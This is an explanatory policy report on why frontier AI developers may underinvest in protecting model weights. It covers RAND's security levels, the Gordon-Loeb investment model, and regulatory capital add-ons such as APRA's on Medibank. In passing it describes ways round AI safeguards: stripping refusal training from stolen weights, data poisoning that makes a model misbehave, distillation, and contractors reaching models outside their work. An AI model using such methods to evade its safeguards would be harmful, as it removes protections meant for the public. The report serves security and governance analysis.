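# Financial and regulatory incentives for securing the model weights of frontier AI developers

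## What are model weights, and who loses when they are stolen?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of them, and they hold almost everything that training produced. They are stored in a file, so anyone with a copy of it and computers powerful enough to run it can use the model.

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the limit of current capability, mostly keep their best weights secret. Guarding the weights costs these companies money and slows their researchers down, while much of the harm from a theft could fall on people outside the company. Governments have used capital requirements, fines and deadlines to address this kind of problem in banks, hospitals and power companies. Whether those tools would work on AI developers depends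 first on what a thief would get and who would be harmed.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, sets out the case for guarding weights. Producing them takes computing power, data and considerable expertise. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids this work and expense, and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) at 2024 prices. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls access to the weights "functionally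 equivalent to having trained the model oneself".

Someone who steals the weights gets the model as it stood on the day of the theft, but not the ability to build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes that ability as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and notes that weights can reveal only some of the methods used to build the model. Because this know-how is scattered, it is much harder to guard than weights, which a company can keep on a few servers and monitor.

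Theft also lets people get around a model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model runs it on machines that the developer controls, so it can filter requests, watch for misuse and shut accounts. Anthropic shut accounts that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights can run the model without these controls. The model will still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can alter them until it no longer refuses. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on a model in the user's own hands are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models that companies give away, but someone with stolen weights can alter them just as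 freely.

### Release and imitation

Some developers publish their weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did so with Kimi K3, and in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter defending the practice. A developer can weigh the risks before publishing. RAND points out that guarding particular copies has no value once the weights are public. Security rules for weights therefore make sense only for models that someone has decided to keep closed.

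Distillation is a different problem, in which someone imitates a closed model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training another model on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported numerous cases of this by Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters, autumn 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

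Distillation imitates a model without taking its weights. The imitator gets only an approximation and still has to pay for a training run. Developers also defend against distillation differently, by limiting queries and spotting suspicious accounts. RAND lists distillation among the ways of getting at a model, so the line between it and weight theft isn't perfectly clear, but a penalty for careless storage would do very little to prevent distillation.

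### Training data

Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so RAND considers it less under their exclusive control than the weights. A thief gains little by copying data scraped from the public web. Private datasets are more sensitive, and an outsider can steal them or a careless supplier can expose them. An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything, by inserting doctored material into the data that can make a model trained on it misbehave later, which security researchers call data poisoning. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists both data poisoning and the theft of industry secrets as threats that valuable AI systems are likely to attract.

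Some of the data also belongs, in a sense, to other people. In October 2026 intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that they obtained chat transcripts from users of Notion, a workplace software company. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers about the theft of their names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. It is not clear how much of this was training material, but it gives an idea of the data an AI supplier holds. Privacy and breach-notification laws already cover records like these, and a company that loses them usually has to tell the people concerned, whereas a theft of weights leaves no list of victims to notify.

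### The five security levels

RAND's study also introduced the scale that people in the field now use to rate how well weights are protected. Its researchers interviewed around thirty experts from governments, security firms and AI companies, collected 38 ways of attacking a developer (from guessing passwords to bribing staff), and assessed which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. A security level, or SL, indicates the strongest class of attacker that a system could probably keep out.

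| Level | Attacker that the system should stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, constant monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and the developer's own disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
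| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to the outside world, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the weights being a large file. If they take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them over a connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. If the limit cut that rate to a thousandth, the same copy would take about six months, giving defenders more time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits would work and whether a company could tolerate them.

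They agreed quite closely about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Where developers stand on this scale is partly guesswork. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker put most frontier developers somewhere between finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker added that nobody states this publicly and that the figure was a personal estimate. If it is about right, the gap matters, because SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that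 level. (RAND has since turned SL3 into a list of 262 controls, in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026).)

In the autumn of 2026 even Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, had to write to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for information. He asked about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights, and about the companies' defences.

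### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

This is slightly at odds with RAND's remark in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked permanently. RAND was referring to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model by the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the weights leaked after the developer had given copies to outsiders. Nobody had to break into the developer's own systems, so whether the leaks count as thefts depends partly on the definition.

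The finding still appears to hold for frontier developers in November 2026. Alper wrote in the autumn that few cases of stolen weights are known, but named no frontier developer that had lost any.

The Fireworks breaches come closest to a counterexample. In the second breach, intruders compromised an outside cloud provider, used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, and stole datasets and "other AI-related data", according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Inc. Russia's summary of the company's 9 November statement lists model weights among the compromised data. The earlier breach also reached partly built models in some cases, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

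Both accounts are second-hand, and neither makes clear whose weights they were. Fireworks is a hosting company, not a frontier developer. It mainly serves open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the valuable part was presumably the versions that customers had adapted for themselves. But the attackers got in through a supplier's supplier, and a frontier developer that keeps copies of its weights on rented machines faces the same kind of risk.

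The lack of publicly known thefts is also weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Intrusions by such groups also often run for years before anyone finds them, so a competent theft in 2025 might well not be publicly known in 2026.

### Who bears the loss

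A developer whose model weights are stolen still has the model and can keep selling access to it, but it loses exclusivity. If the thief offers the same model at a lower price, the developer's revenue falls, and if a rival studies the weights and catches up, the developer's lead shrinks. A thief who stole GPT-4's weights would have saved the $78 million the model reportedly cost to train. OpenAI could have lost far more than that if a lead of several months is worth billions, or almost nothing if the thief were an intelligence service that used the model quietly and never competed for customers.

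The rest is external loss, the harm that falls on people other than the developer. It includes harm to the victims of anyone who misuses a model after its safeguards are gone, such as a company that suffers a break-in or, in the worst case, the targets of a biological attack. It also includes damage to national security. Gekker and colleagues, several of whom disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, say a theft would hurt national competitiveness as well as the developer's business. Khanna wrote in his letters that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. These are a politician's warnings rather than measurements, but neither harm would show up in full in a developer's accounts.

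How the total loss is divided depends on who steals the model. The developer bears much of the loss when a commercial rival steals a model to sell it, but when a criminal gang uses one for fraud, the loss falls on the people defrauded. Theft by a foreign military may hardly reduce the developer's revenue. Yet the most expensive protections, those of SL4 and SL5, are aimed at states, whose use of a stolen model may hurt the developer's business least. The argument that developers will spend too little on security starts from this mismatch.

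There is an argument that the whole problem is smaller than it seems, because a stolen model still has to run on something. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from the observation that developers had begun to improve their models' answers by spending more computing power on each one (this is inference, as opposed to training). Imagine that training stays at the scale of GPT-4 while the computing power behind each answer grows a hundredfold. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two, counting in powers of ten:

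effective scale = training scale + 0.7 × inference scale

A hundredfold increase is two powers of ten, which is worth 1.4 powers of ten in training, or a training run about 25 times as large. The stolen file contains none of that gain. The thief saves only the cost of a GPT-4-sized run, and Ord cites an estimate that this cost falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that once cost $78 million would cost about $5 million two years later. Serving the stolen model on the scale of today's leading products would cost far more than the original training did.

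The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the premise. Ord also considers a future in which developers use the extra computing power during training. For instance, they might have a slow, expensive version of a model find good solutions, then train the next model on them. The improvement would then end up in the weights, making the file more valuable.

The cost of running a stolen model also depends on how much the thief uses it. A group that wants help with one weapon or one break-in does not need to serve millions of customers. A thief may also avoid paying. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes attackers who run their work on other people's AI systems and leave the owners with the cost, although hijacking enough hardware for a frontier model would be much harder. High running costs therefore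 probably protect the developer against a thief who wants to become a competitor. They do much less to protect the public against a thief with one narrow and dangerous purpose, or against a state with its own data centres, so they may reduce the developer's losses more than everyone else's.

Regulators in other industries have several ways to shift some of that external loss back to the company that could have prevented it. They can fine the company after finding a lapse. If a supervisor finds weak security at a bank or insurer, it can raise the capital requirement, the minimum of its own funds that the firm must hold, which imposes a cost before any theft occurs. Supervisors can also set milestones, which are dated steps in a repair programme that they check, with a consequence if the company misses one.

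## Why might a developer spend too little on security?

Companies usually guard their valuable assets without a law requiring it, and weights may be a frontier developer's most valuable asset. Even so, a developer might spend too little on protecting them, partly because of how developers compete and partly because of who bears the losses from a theft.

### The case for leaving it to developers

In a 2024 review of AI regulation, the research group Convergence Analysis argued against intervention. Leading developers have plenty of money and expertise and a strong interest in protecting their intellectual property. They already run large security teams, so the group thought a legal mandate would probably change little. It also doubted that governments could enforce one. Agencies have enforced privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation unevenly, and judging how well a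 developer guards its weights would be harder.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) set out much the same argument before answering it. They add that several developers have published security frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Strict rules could also keep smaller companies out of the market, or slow American developers down while Chinese competitors face no similar rules.

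Developers' precautions in 2026 give this argument some support. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of them. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security and walled off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and before listing on the stock market it warned investors that people using false identities keep applying to work there. These measures are expensive and inconvenient, and the companies seem to have adopted them voluntarily.

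The part of the argument about customers and reputation is weaker. It works well for user data, because customers whose records leak are harmed and may leave, but the theft of weights doesn't disrupt a customer's service. Convergence Analysis lists fines and lost trust as what developers fear from leaks of user data. For leaks of weights, it lists outsiders running the model and removing its safeguards, which is mostly a danger to people other than the developer.

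A theft also can't hurt a developer's reputation if the public never hears about it, and sometimes even the developer doesn't know. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the gap the same day, but it had been open for several weeks. Customers could hardly have reacted during that time to a lapse that the company itself had missed, although the contractors only gained use of a model and did not get its weights.

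### Losses the developer doesn't count

*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, says that private firms may engage in "rational underinvestment" in security because part of the harm from a cyberattack falls on outsiders. A developer's managers could estimate every risk correctly and still spend too little if they count only what a theft would cost the company.

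Mitch and colleagues compare the incentives of AI developers with those of chemical plant owners. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, so sabotage could hurt the neighbours far more than the owner. The owner therefore has too little reason to pay for the protection the neighbours would want. Mitch and colleagues think market incentives are especially likely to fall short for AI developers when the attacker is a highly capable state.

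Recent assessments fit that worry. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

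Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic disputed the description and said RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had conceded much of the point in its own risk report in August, where it treated sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

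You would expect a developer that counted only its own losses to stop at roughly SL3, because theft by a state may hardly reduce its revenue. But the ratings would look the same if SL4 were very hard to build and developers had not had time to build it, so they are consistent with underspending but do not prove it. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

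### Racing

Rosen lists measures the companies still need, including cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. All of these slow research. A researcher who needs permission to use the weights will run fewer experiments than one who can copy them freely. A developer that expects a few months' lead to be worth billions may care much more about that delay than about the salaries of its security staff.

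Mitch and colleagues say developers are under pressure to cut corners for this reason, and cite former employees who said that not wanting to slow progress had led to a lax approach to safety and security. This evidence is fairly thin, because it comes from a 2024 press report and only a few of the 17 people the RAND team interviewed were current employees of AI companies. It makes the pressure believable but doesn't show how much it weakens security.

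Competition can also discourage spending on security. Suppose two developers are level with each other, and a set of protections would delay either one by a month. If both adopt the protections, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, it falls a month behind. Each may therefore wait for the other, even if both would prefer that everyone be careful. A careless rival also reduces the public benefit of the careful developer's spending, since a thief who wants a model of that quality can steal it from the easier target.

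Electricity companies and the payment card industry faced a version of this problem, in which one badly protected firm could endanger the whole system. Mitch and colleagues found that both industries responded by writing common standards. The researchers think shared requirements can reduce the competitive disadvantage of spending on security, as long as each firm trusts that the others will be held to them. Such requirements would not reduce the disadvantage against foreign competitors that are not subject to them.

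Anthropic has argued that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and gives this as one reason for wanting a "coordinated, verifiable" approach to the pace of development. This suggests that Anthropic sees limits to what one developer can do alone, though a leading company might also benefit if the competitors behind it had to slow down.

Developers also disagree about how much external loss there is to prevent. In 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist called worries about catastrophic harm from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Someone who believes that has little reason to pay for SL5 and wouldn't consider it a market failure if developers refused to.

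### How much should a firm spend?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a piece of information, if it cares only about its own expected costs. Their model has four quantities:

- z is the extra money the firm spends on security, on top of whatever it already does.
- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra.
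- L is the firm's loss from a breach, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. If an attack is certain, L is just the loss.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z.

With no extra spending, S equals v. Each additional dollar lowers S, but by less than the dollar before it, and no finite amount brings S to zero. Spending z therefore cuts the firm's expected loss from vL to SL, and the firm chooses z to make this as large as possible:

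net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

The firm should keep spending on security until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Further spending would still make it safer, but would cost more than it saves in expected losses.

The best z depends on how quickly S falls as z rises. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions, S = v/(1 + az)^b and S = v^(az + 1), where a and b (b ≥ 1) describe how much protection the spending buys. They proved that for both families the best z never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of vL, the loss the firm would expect with no extra spending.

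The best budget is often much lower than this 37% ceiling. When b = 1, for instance, it never exceeds 25%. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every function that meets their basic assumptions.

In the second family, the best choice can be to spend nothing extra on protecting information that is very likely to be stolen whatever the firm does. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra spending makes sense only if v is between about 10% and 70%. The University of Maryland (2007), where both economists worked, says researchers have tested the model in several settings and at least partly confirmed it.

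The original model counts only the firm's own losses. Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou included losses to others, or external losses, in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), which Mitch and colleagues cite. They found the best spending for society by replacing the firm's loss with the total loss. The ceiling on that spending is 37% of the total expected loss, so it is higher than the original ceiling by 37% of the expected external loss. The firm's own choice stays the same because the firm doesn't count the external loss.

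### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up to show how the model works. Suppose that an attack is certain and succeeds with probability S = v/(1 + az), where z is the developer's extra spending on security, v = 0.1 and a = 0.02 per $1 million. A developer that spends nothing extra has a 10% chance of losing its weights. Spending $50 million halves that to 5%, but halving it again takes another $100 million. Suppose also that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $50 billion.

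For this function, the best spending is:

z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

If L is $5 billion (5,000 in millions), avL is 0.02 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 10. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, so z is (3.16 − 1)/0.02, or about $108 million. If L is $50 billion, z is $450 million.

| | Counting the developer's loss | Counting the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss with no extra spending | $500 million | $5 billion |
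| Best extra spending | $108 million | $450 million |
| Spending as a share of that expected loss | 22% | 9% |
| Remaining chance of theft | 3.2% | 1% |

Raising security spending from $108 million to $450 million would cost the developer another $342 million but reduce its own expected loss by only $108 million. It would also reduce everyone else's expected loss by $973 million, so the total benefit would exceed the cost even though the developer would be worse off. Regulators can try to close this gap by increasing the loss the developer faces, for example with a fine.

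Even a huge external loss doesn't justify unlimited spending. In the example, the total loss is ten times the private one, but the best budget is only about four times as large, because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody knows v. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding it, and frontier developers have no public record of thefts from which to estimate it. If the developer in the example thinks its starting risk is 1% instead of 10%, its best extra spending falls from $108 million to zero. If it thinks the risk is 20%, its best extra spending rises to about $174 million. A manager who would rather spend the money on computing power can probably find a respectable estimate that supports doing so, and a regulator would struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

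Gordon and Loeb also say that they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. In the model, a firm is indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. When the loss might be a biological attack, most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. The $450 million would then be too low, even if all the other figures were right.

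The model holds the threat fixed, but attackers adapt. Suppose they find ways around the developer's defences, so that each dollar buys half as much protection and a falls to 0.01. The developer's best spending rises to about $124 million, but the remaining risk still rises from 3.2% to 4.5%. If a falls to a tenth of its original value, the best choice is to spend nothing extra. A stronger attacker can therefore lead a firm that counts only its own losses either to spend more or to spend nothing extra.

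A leading state may be able to steal the weights however much the developer spends. Gordon and Loeb find that their 37% limit still holds for the first family of functions when spending cannot remove some of the risk. Suppose that, in the example, 4 of the 10 percentage points of risk come from such a state. The best budget then falls to about $72 million for the developer and $337 million for society, and even the larger budget leaves a 4.8% chance of theft. Regulation could still close the gap between the two budgets, but no penalty on the developer can remove the last 4 points. Rosen wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, which might reduce this part of the risk.

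The smooth curve is probably the least realistic part of the model. It assumes that every extra dollar buys a little more safety, but isolating a computer system may achieve little until the job is nearly finished. Gordon and Loeb's result depends on there being no such fixed costs. The developer in the example comes out about $234 million ahead at its best budget, so it would spend nothing if it had to pay a fixed cost larger than that before any of the protection worked. Society's net gain at its own best budget is about $4 billion, so a fixed cost of $1 billion would be well worth paying for society but not for the developer. The simple model predicts that developers will spend somewhat too little on the upgrade to SL4 or SL5, but if these levels have large fixed costs, as they may, developers might skip it entirely.

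Delay is harder to account for because it doesn't appear in the security budget. If every dollar the developer spends on security also costs it two dollars in lost research time, its optimal spending drops to about $41 million and the remaining risk rises to 5.5%.

It is less clear how much that delay harms society. Society does lose if useful products arrive later. But if the developer mainly loses customers to a rival, the rival gains what the developer loses, and the best security budget for society stays close to $450 million. A rule that slowed both companies equally would remove much of the developer's private cost. Without such a rule, the developer would choose to spend $450 million only if it faced a loss of $150 billion, three times the total harm from a theft.

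## How does a capital requirement put a price on weak security?

Supervisors of banks and insurers can raise a firm's capital requirement when its security is weak, which costs the firm money for as long as the weakness lasts. A fine for a stolen model can only be imposed after someone has noticed the theft.

### Why banks and insurers hold capital

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later. Suppose it has $100 of investments and expects to owe its policyholders $80. The remaining $20, which belongs to the shareholders, is its capital. If the investments lose $15, the shareholders bear the whole loss and every policyholder still gets paid. A $25 loss would leave some claims unpaid. Shareholders may prefer the insurer to hold less capital than policyholders would, because shareholders keep the profits in good years but share the losses with policyholders in the worst ones. Supervisors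 therefore require insurers to hold a minimum amount of capital.

An insurer invests the capital it is required to hold, rather than keeping it as cash, and earns a return on it. The requirement limits how much of that capital the insurer can give back to shareholders or replace with debt.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, bases the minimum capital for health insurers on the losses they could suffer in a very bad year. *A new fight?* (2023), by the law firm Clyde & Co, explains that an insurer that starts the year with the minimum and then suffers losses at the 99.5% confidence level (roughly the worst year in 200) should still have enough to meet its obligations. To calculate the minimum, the insurer adds up separate charges for different risks, including operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes,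 people or systems and includes cyberattacks. If APRA finds a weakness at one insurer, it can use a capital add-on to increase that insurer's charge without changing any other insurer's.

### The Medibank breach

Medibank, Australia's largest health insurer, was the first company to receive an add-on from APRA in response to a cyberattack. Medibank disclosed the attack in October 2022 and said the following month that an intruder had taken the records of about 9.7 million current and former customers. According to Clyde & Co, the intruder also accessed health claims for about 480,000 of them, including codes that can reveal a diagnosis. Medibank refused to pay a ransom of US$10 million, and the intruder published the data.

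In June 2023, about eight months after the breach, APRA (2023) announced that it would raise Medibank's capital requirement by A$250 million from 1 July. The increase would stay until Medibank had completed an agreed repair programme to APRA's satisfaction. Medibank had already closed the gaps that let the intruder in, but APRA thought it had more to do on security and data management. APRA also ordered a technology review focused on governance and risk culture, and said it expected Medibank to consider cutting executives' pay where appropriate. Suzanne Smith, an APRA board member, said the aim was to ensure that Medibank "expedites its remediation program".

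Medibank's shares fell by as much as 4.6% that day, their worst intraday fall since late October, when news of the breach was fresh, according to BusinessWorld's *Australia regulator tells Medibank to set aside $167 mln after data breach*, a Reuters story. The company was worth roughly A$10 billion, so at the low point its value had fallen by more than A$400 million, far more than the add-on was likely to cost. One explanation, from Citigroup analyst Nigel Pittaway, was that the announcement would make investors worry about further consequences of the attack. He thought Medibank could "relatively easily deal" with the requirement but would be unable to return capital to shareholders in the near term beyond its ordinary dividend.

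Medibank already had enough capital to meet the new requirement. It said in its reply to APRA that it would still have A$148 million of unallocated capital afterwards, the same as a year earlier. It also said that it would not reduce its target for health insurance capital for now, and that the add-on would last until it had met "key remediation milestones" still to be agreed.

The privacy regulator took a slower route. In June 2024 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner sued Medibank in the Federal Court, alleging that from March 2021 to October 2022 the company had failed to take reasonable steps to protect its customers' data. The regulator's account of the attack is mundane. A contractor's employee saved his Medibank login details in his personal web browser, and malware on his home computer stole them. The intruder could then log in from outside because Medibank did not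 ask for a second proof of identity. Security software raised alerts in late August, but Medibank did not recognise the intrusion until October, by which time the intruder had copied about 520 gigabytes. (A large model's weights might take up about four times as much.)

Medibank said it would defend the case. The law at the time allowed a penalty of up to A$2.22 million for each contravention. If the court counted one contravention for every person affected, the theoretical maximum would exceed A$21 trillion, several times the size of the Australian economy, so it is almost no use for predicting what Medibank might pay. Customers and shareholders have also brought class actions. Clyde & Co thought the shareholders' claim was the first to rest on an alleged breach of an APRA standard, in this case the one on information security.

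APRA had not lifted the add-on by 30 June 2026, three years after imposing it, according to Medibank's *Financial results for year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Medibank described its security programme as "largely embedded" and expected its remaining costs from the breach to come mainly from investigations and litigation. The accounts also show how much the add-on matters to the calculation:

| Part of the requirement, June 2026 | A$ million |
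|---|---|
| Insurance risk | 186.6 |
| Investment risk | 242.1 |
| Operational risk, before the add-on | 171.7 |
| APRA's add-on | 250.0 |
| Reduction because bad events rarely all coincide | −94.8 |
| Total for the health fund | 755.6 |

The add-on more than doubled the charge for operational risk and raised the whole requirement by about half.

### What A$250 million costs

A firm that pays a A$250 million fine has A$250 million less. Medibank still owns its A$250 million and earns a return on it, and can use the money freely once APRA accepts the repairs. In the meantime, shareholders have money tied up in safe investments when they could have put it into something more profitable. The yearly cost is roughly:

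annual cost = add-on × (cost of equity − return on safe assets)

The cost of equity is the return that shareholders expect for risking their money. If it is 6 percentage points higher than the return on safe assets, A$250 million costs A$15 million a year, which is about A$41,000 a day, or A$45 million over the first three years. The 6-point gap is a plausible assumption. Medibank's defensive investments earned 4.92% in the year to June 2026 (*2026 Full year results*, 2026), so the assumption implies that its shareholders wanted about 11%.

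Even A$15 million may overstate the cost. Economists since Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller in 1958 have pointed out that a firm with more equity is a safer investment, so its shareholders should accept a lower return. Without taxes or other frictions, this would cancel the cost. Real firms face both, and finance chiefs behave as if equity were expensive. Clyde & Co suggests that most of them would worry more about capital charges than about fines. Capital can be expensive to raise, holding too much of it can make insurance policies less affordable, and the money might be more productive elsewhere.

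The firm bears the cost of the add-on until it finishes the repairs, which gives it a reason to hurry. Suppose the repairs cost A$100 million and the firm pays 8% a year for its money. Postponing the work by a year saves A$8 million, but if the add-on costs A$15 million a year, the delay leaves the firm A$7 million worse off. A fine for the original breach would not have this effect, because the firm would owe the same amount however long the repairs took.

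In the earlier invented example, moving from the smaller security budget to the larger one left the AI developer $234 million worse off. Assuming the same 6-point gap, a supervisor would need to impose a capital add-on of about $3.9 billion for one year, or $1.3 billion for three years, to make the larger budget worthwhile. No supervisor can impose one on a frontier developer today, though requiring money in escrow might have a similar effect. The supervisor would need to judge whether the developer had done the security work, but would not need to know the probability of a theft or even whether one had happened.

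### Commonwealth Bank and DBS

APRA had used the tool five years earlier on Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, for weaknesses that had little to do with hacking. The bank had broken anti-money-laundering rules, mis-sold insurance and charged customers for financial advice they never received. An inquiry concluded that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution", and APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's capital requirement in May 2018, according to FX News Group's *APRA removes CBA’s $500M operational risk capital add-on*.

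APRA removed this add-on in two stages. It halved the amount in November 2020 in recognition of the bank's progress, according to Banking Day's *APRA removes CBA capital impost*, and removed the rest in September 2022. Before the second removal, the bank had to complete every recommendation of the inquiry, and APRA had to confirm that the repairs were "sustainable and well-embedded", according to InvestorDaily's *APRA removes big four’s remaining $500m capital charge*. At a 6-point gap, the add-on would have cost the bank about A$205 million in total over more than four years, during which it usually earned between A$7 billion and A$10 billion a year.

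Releasing the add-on in stages rewards partial progress. If a firm gets no relief until it has finished everything, it must hold as much extra capital halfway through the programme as it did at the start. The disadvantage of staged release is that the incentive weakens just as the firm reaches what may be the hardest repairs. Medibank had received no staged reduction by June 2026.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) instead multiplied the amount that DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank, had to count for operational risk, so that the extra requirement would grow with the bank. After a two-day failure of DBS's digital services in November 2021, MAS set the multiplier at 1.5 in February 2022, which added about S$930 million to the bank's required capital. After two more failures, in March and May 2023, MAS raised the multiplier to 1.8, which brought the total added capital to about S$1.6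 billion.

After further failures that autumn, MAS barred DBS for six months from making non-essential changes to its computer systems or buying new businesses. When the pause ended in April 2024, MAS said DBS had made progress but kept the multiplier at 1.8. These were system failures, not security breaches, but the comparison is useful because the underlying problem, neglected maintenance of complicated systems, is similar.

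| Firm | Weakness | Extra capital | What happened next | Yearly cost at a 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Governance and risk culture | A$1 billion, May 2018 | Halved in November 2020, removed in September 2022 | A$60 million, then A$30 million |
| Allianz Australia | Risk governance | A$250 million, 2019 | Cut to A$150 million in December 2020, removed in July 2022 | A$15 million, then A$9 million |
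| National Australia Bank | Risk management and culture | A$500 million, July 2019 | Removed after the bank completed its repairs | A$30 million |
| DBS | Failures of digital services | S$930 million, February 2022 | Raised to S$1.6 billion in May 2023, still in place in April 2024 | S$56 million, then S$96 million |
| Medibank | Information security | A$250 million, July 2023 | Still in place in June 2026 | A$15 million |

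The amounts look like rough judgments. APRA's announcement gave no calculation for Medibank's A$250 million, the same round number APRA had chosen for Allianz, a different kind of insurer with a different weakness. An add-on puts a price on weak security, but that price isn't a reliable estimate of the harm.

### The Basel formula

Banks also have a standard formula for operational risk, which could in principle price security without a supervisor deciding case by case. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, published the current version in 2017:

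required capital = BIC × ILM

BIC, the business indicator component, measures the size of the bank. It is calculated from a figure based on the bank's income from lending, fees and trading, averaged over three years. The BIC is 12% of the first €1 billion of this figure, plus 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, plus 18% of anything above that. A bank with a figure of €10 billion has a BIC of €1.47 billion.

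ILM, the internal loss multiplier, adjusts that amount for the bank's record:

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

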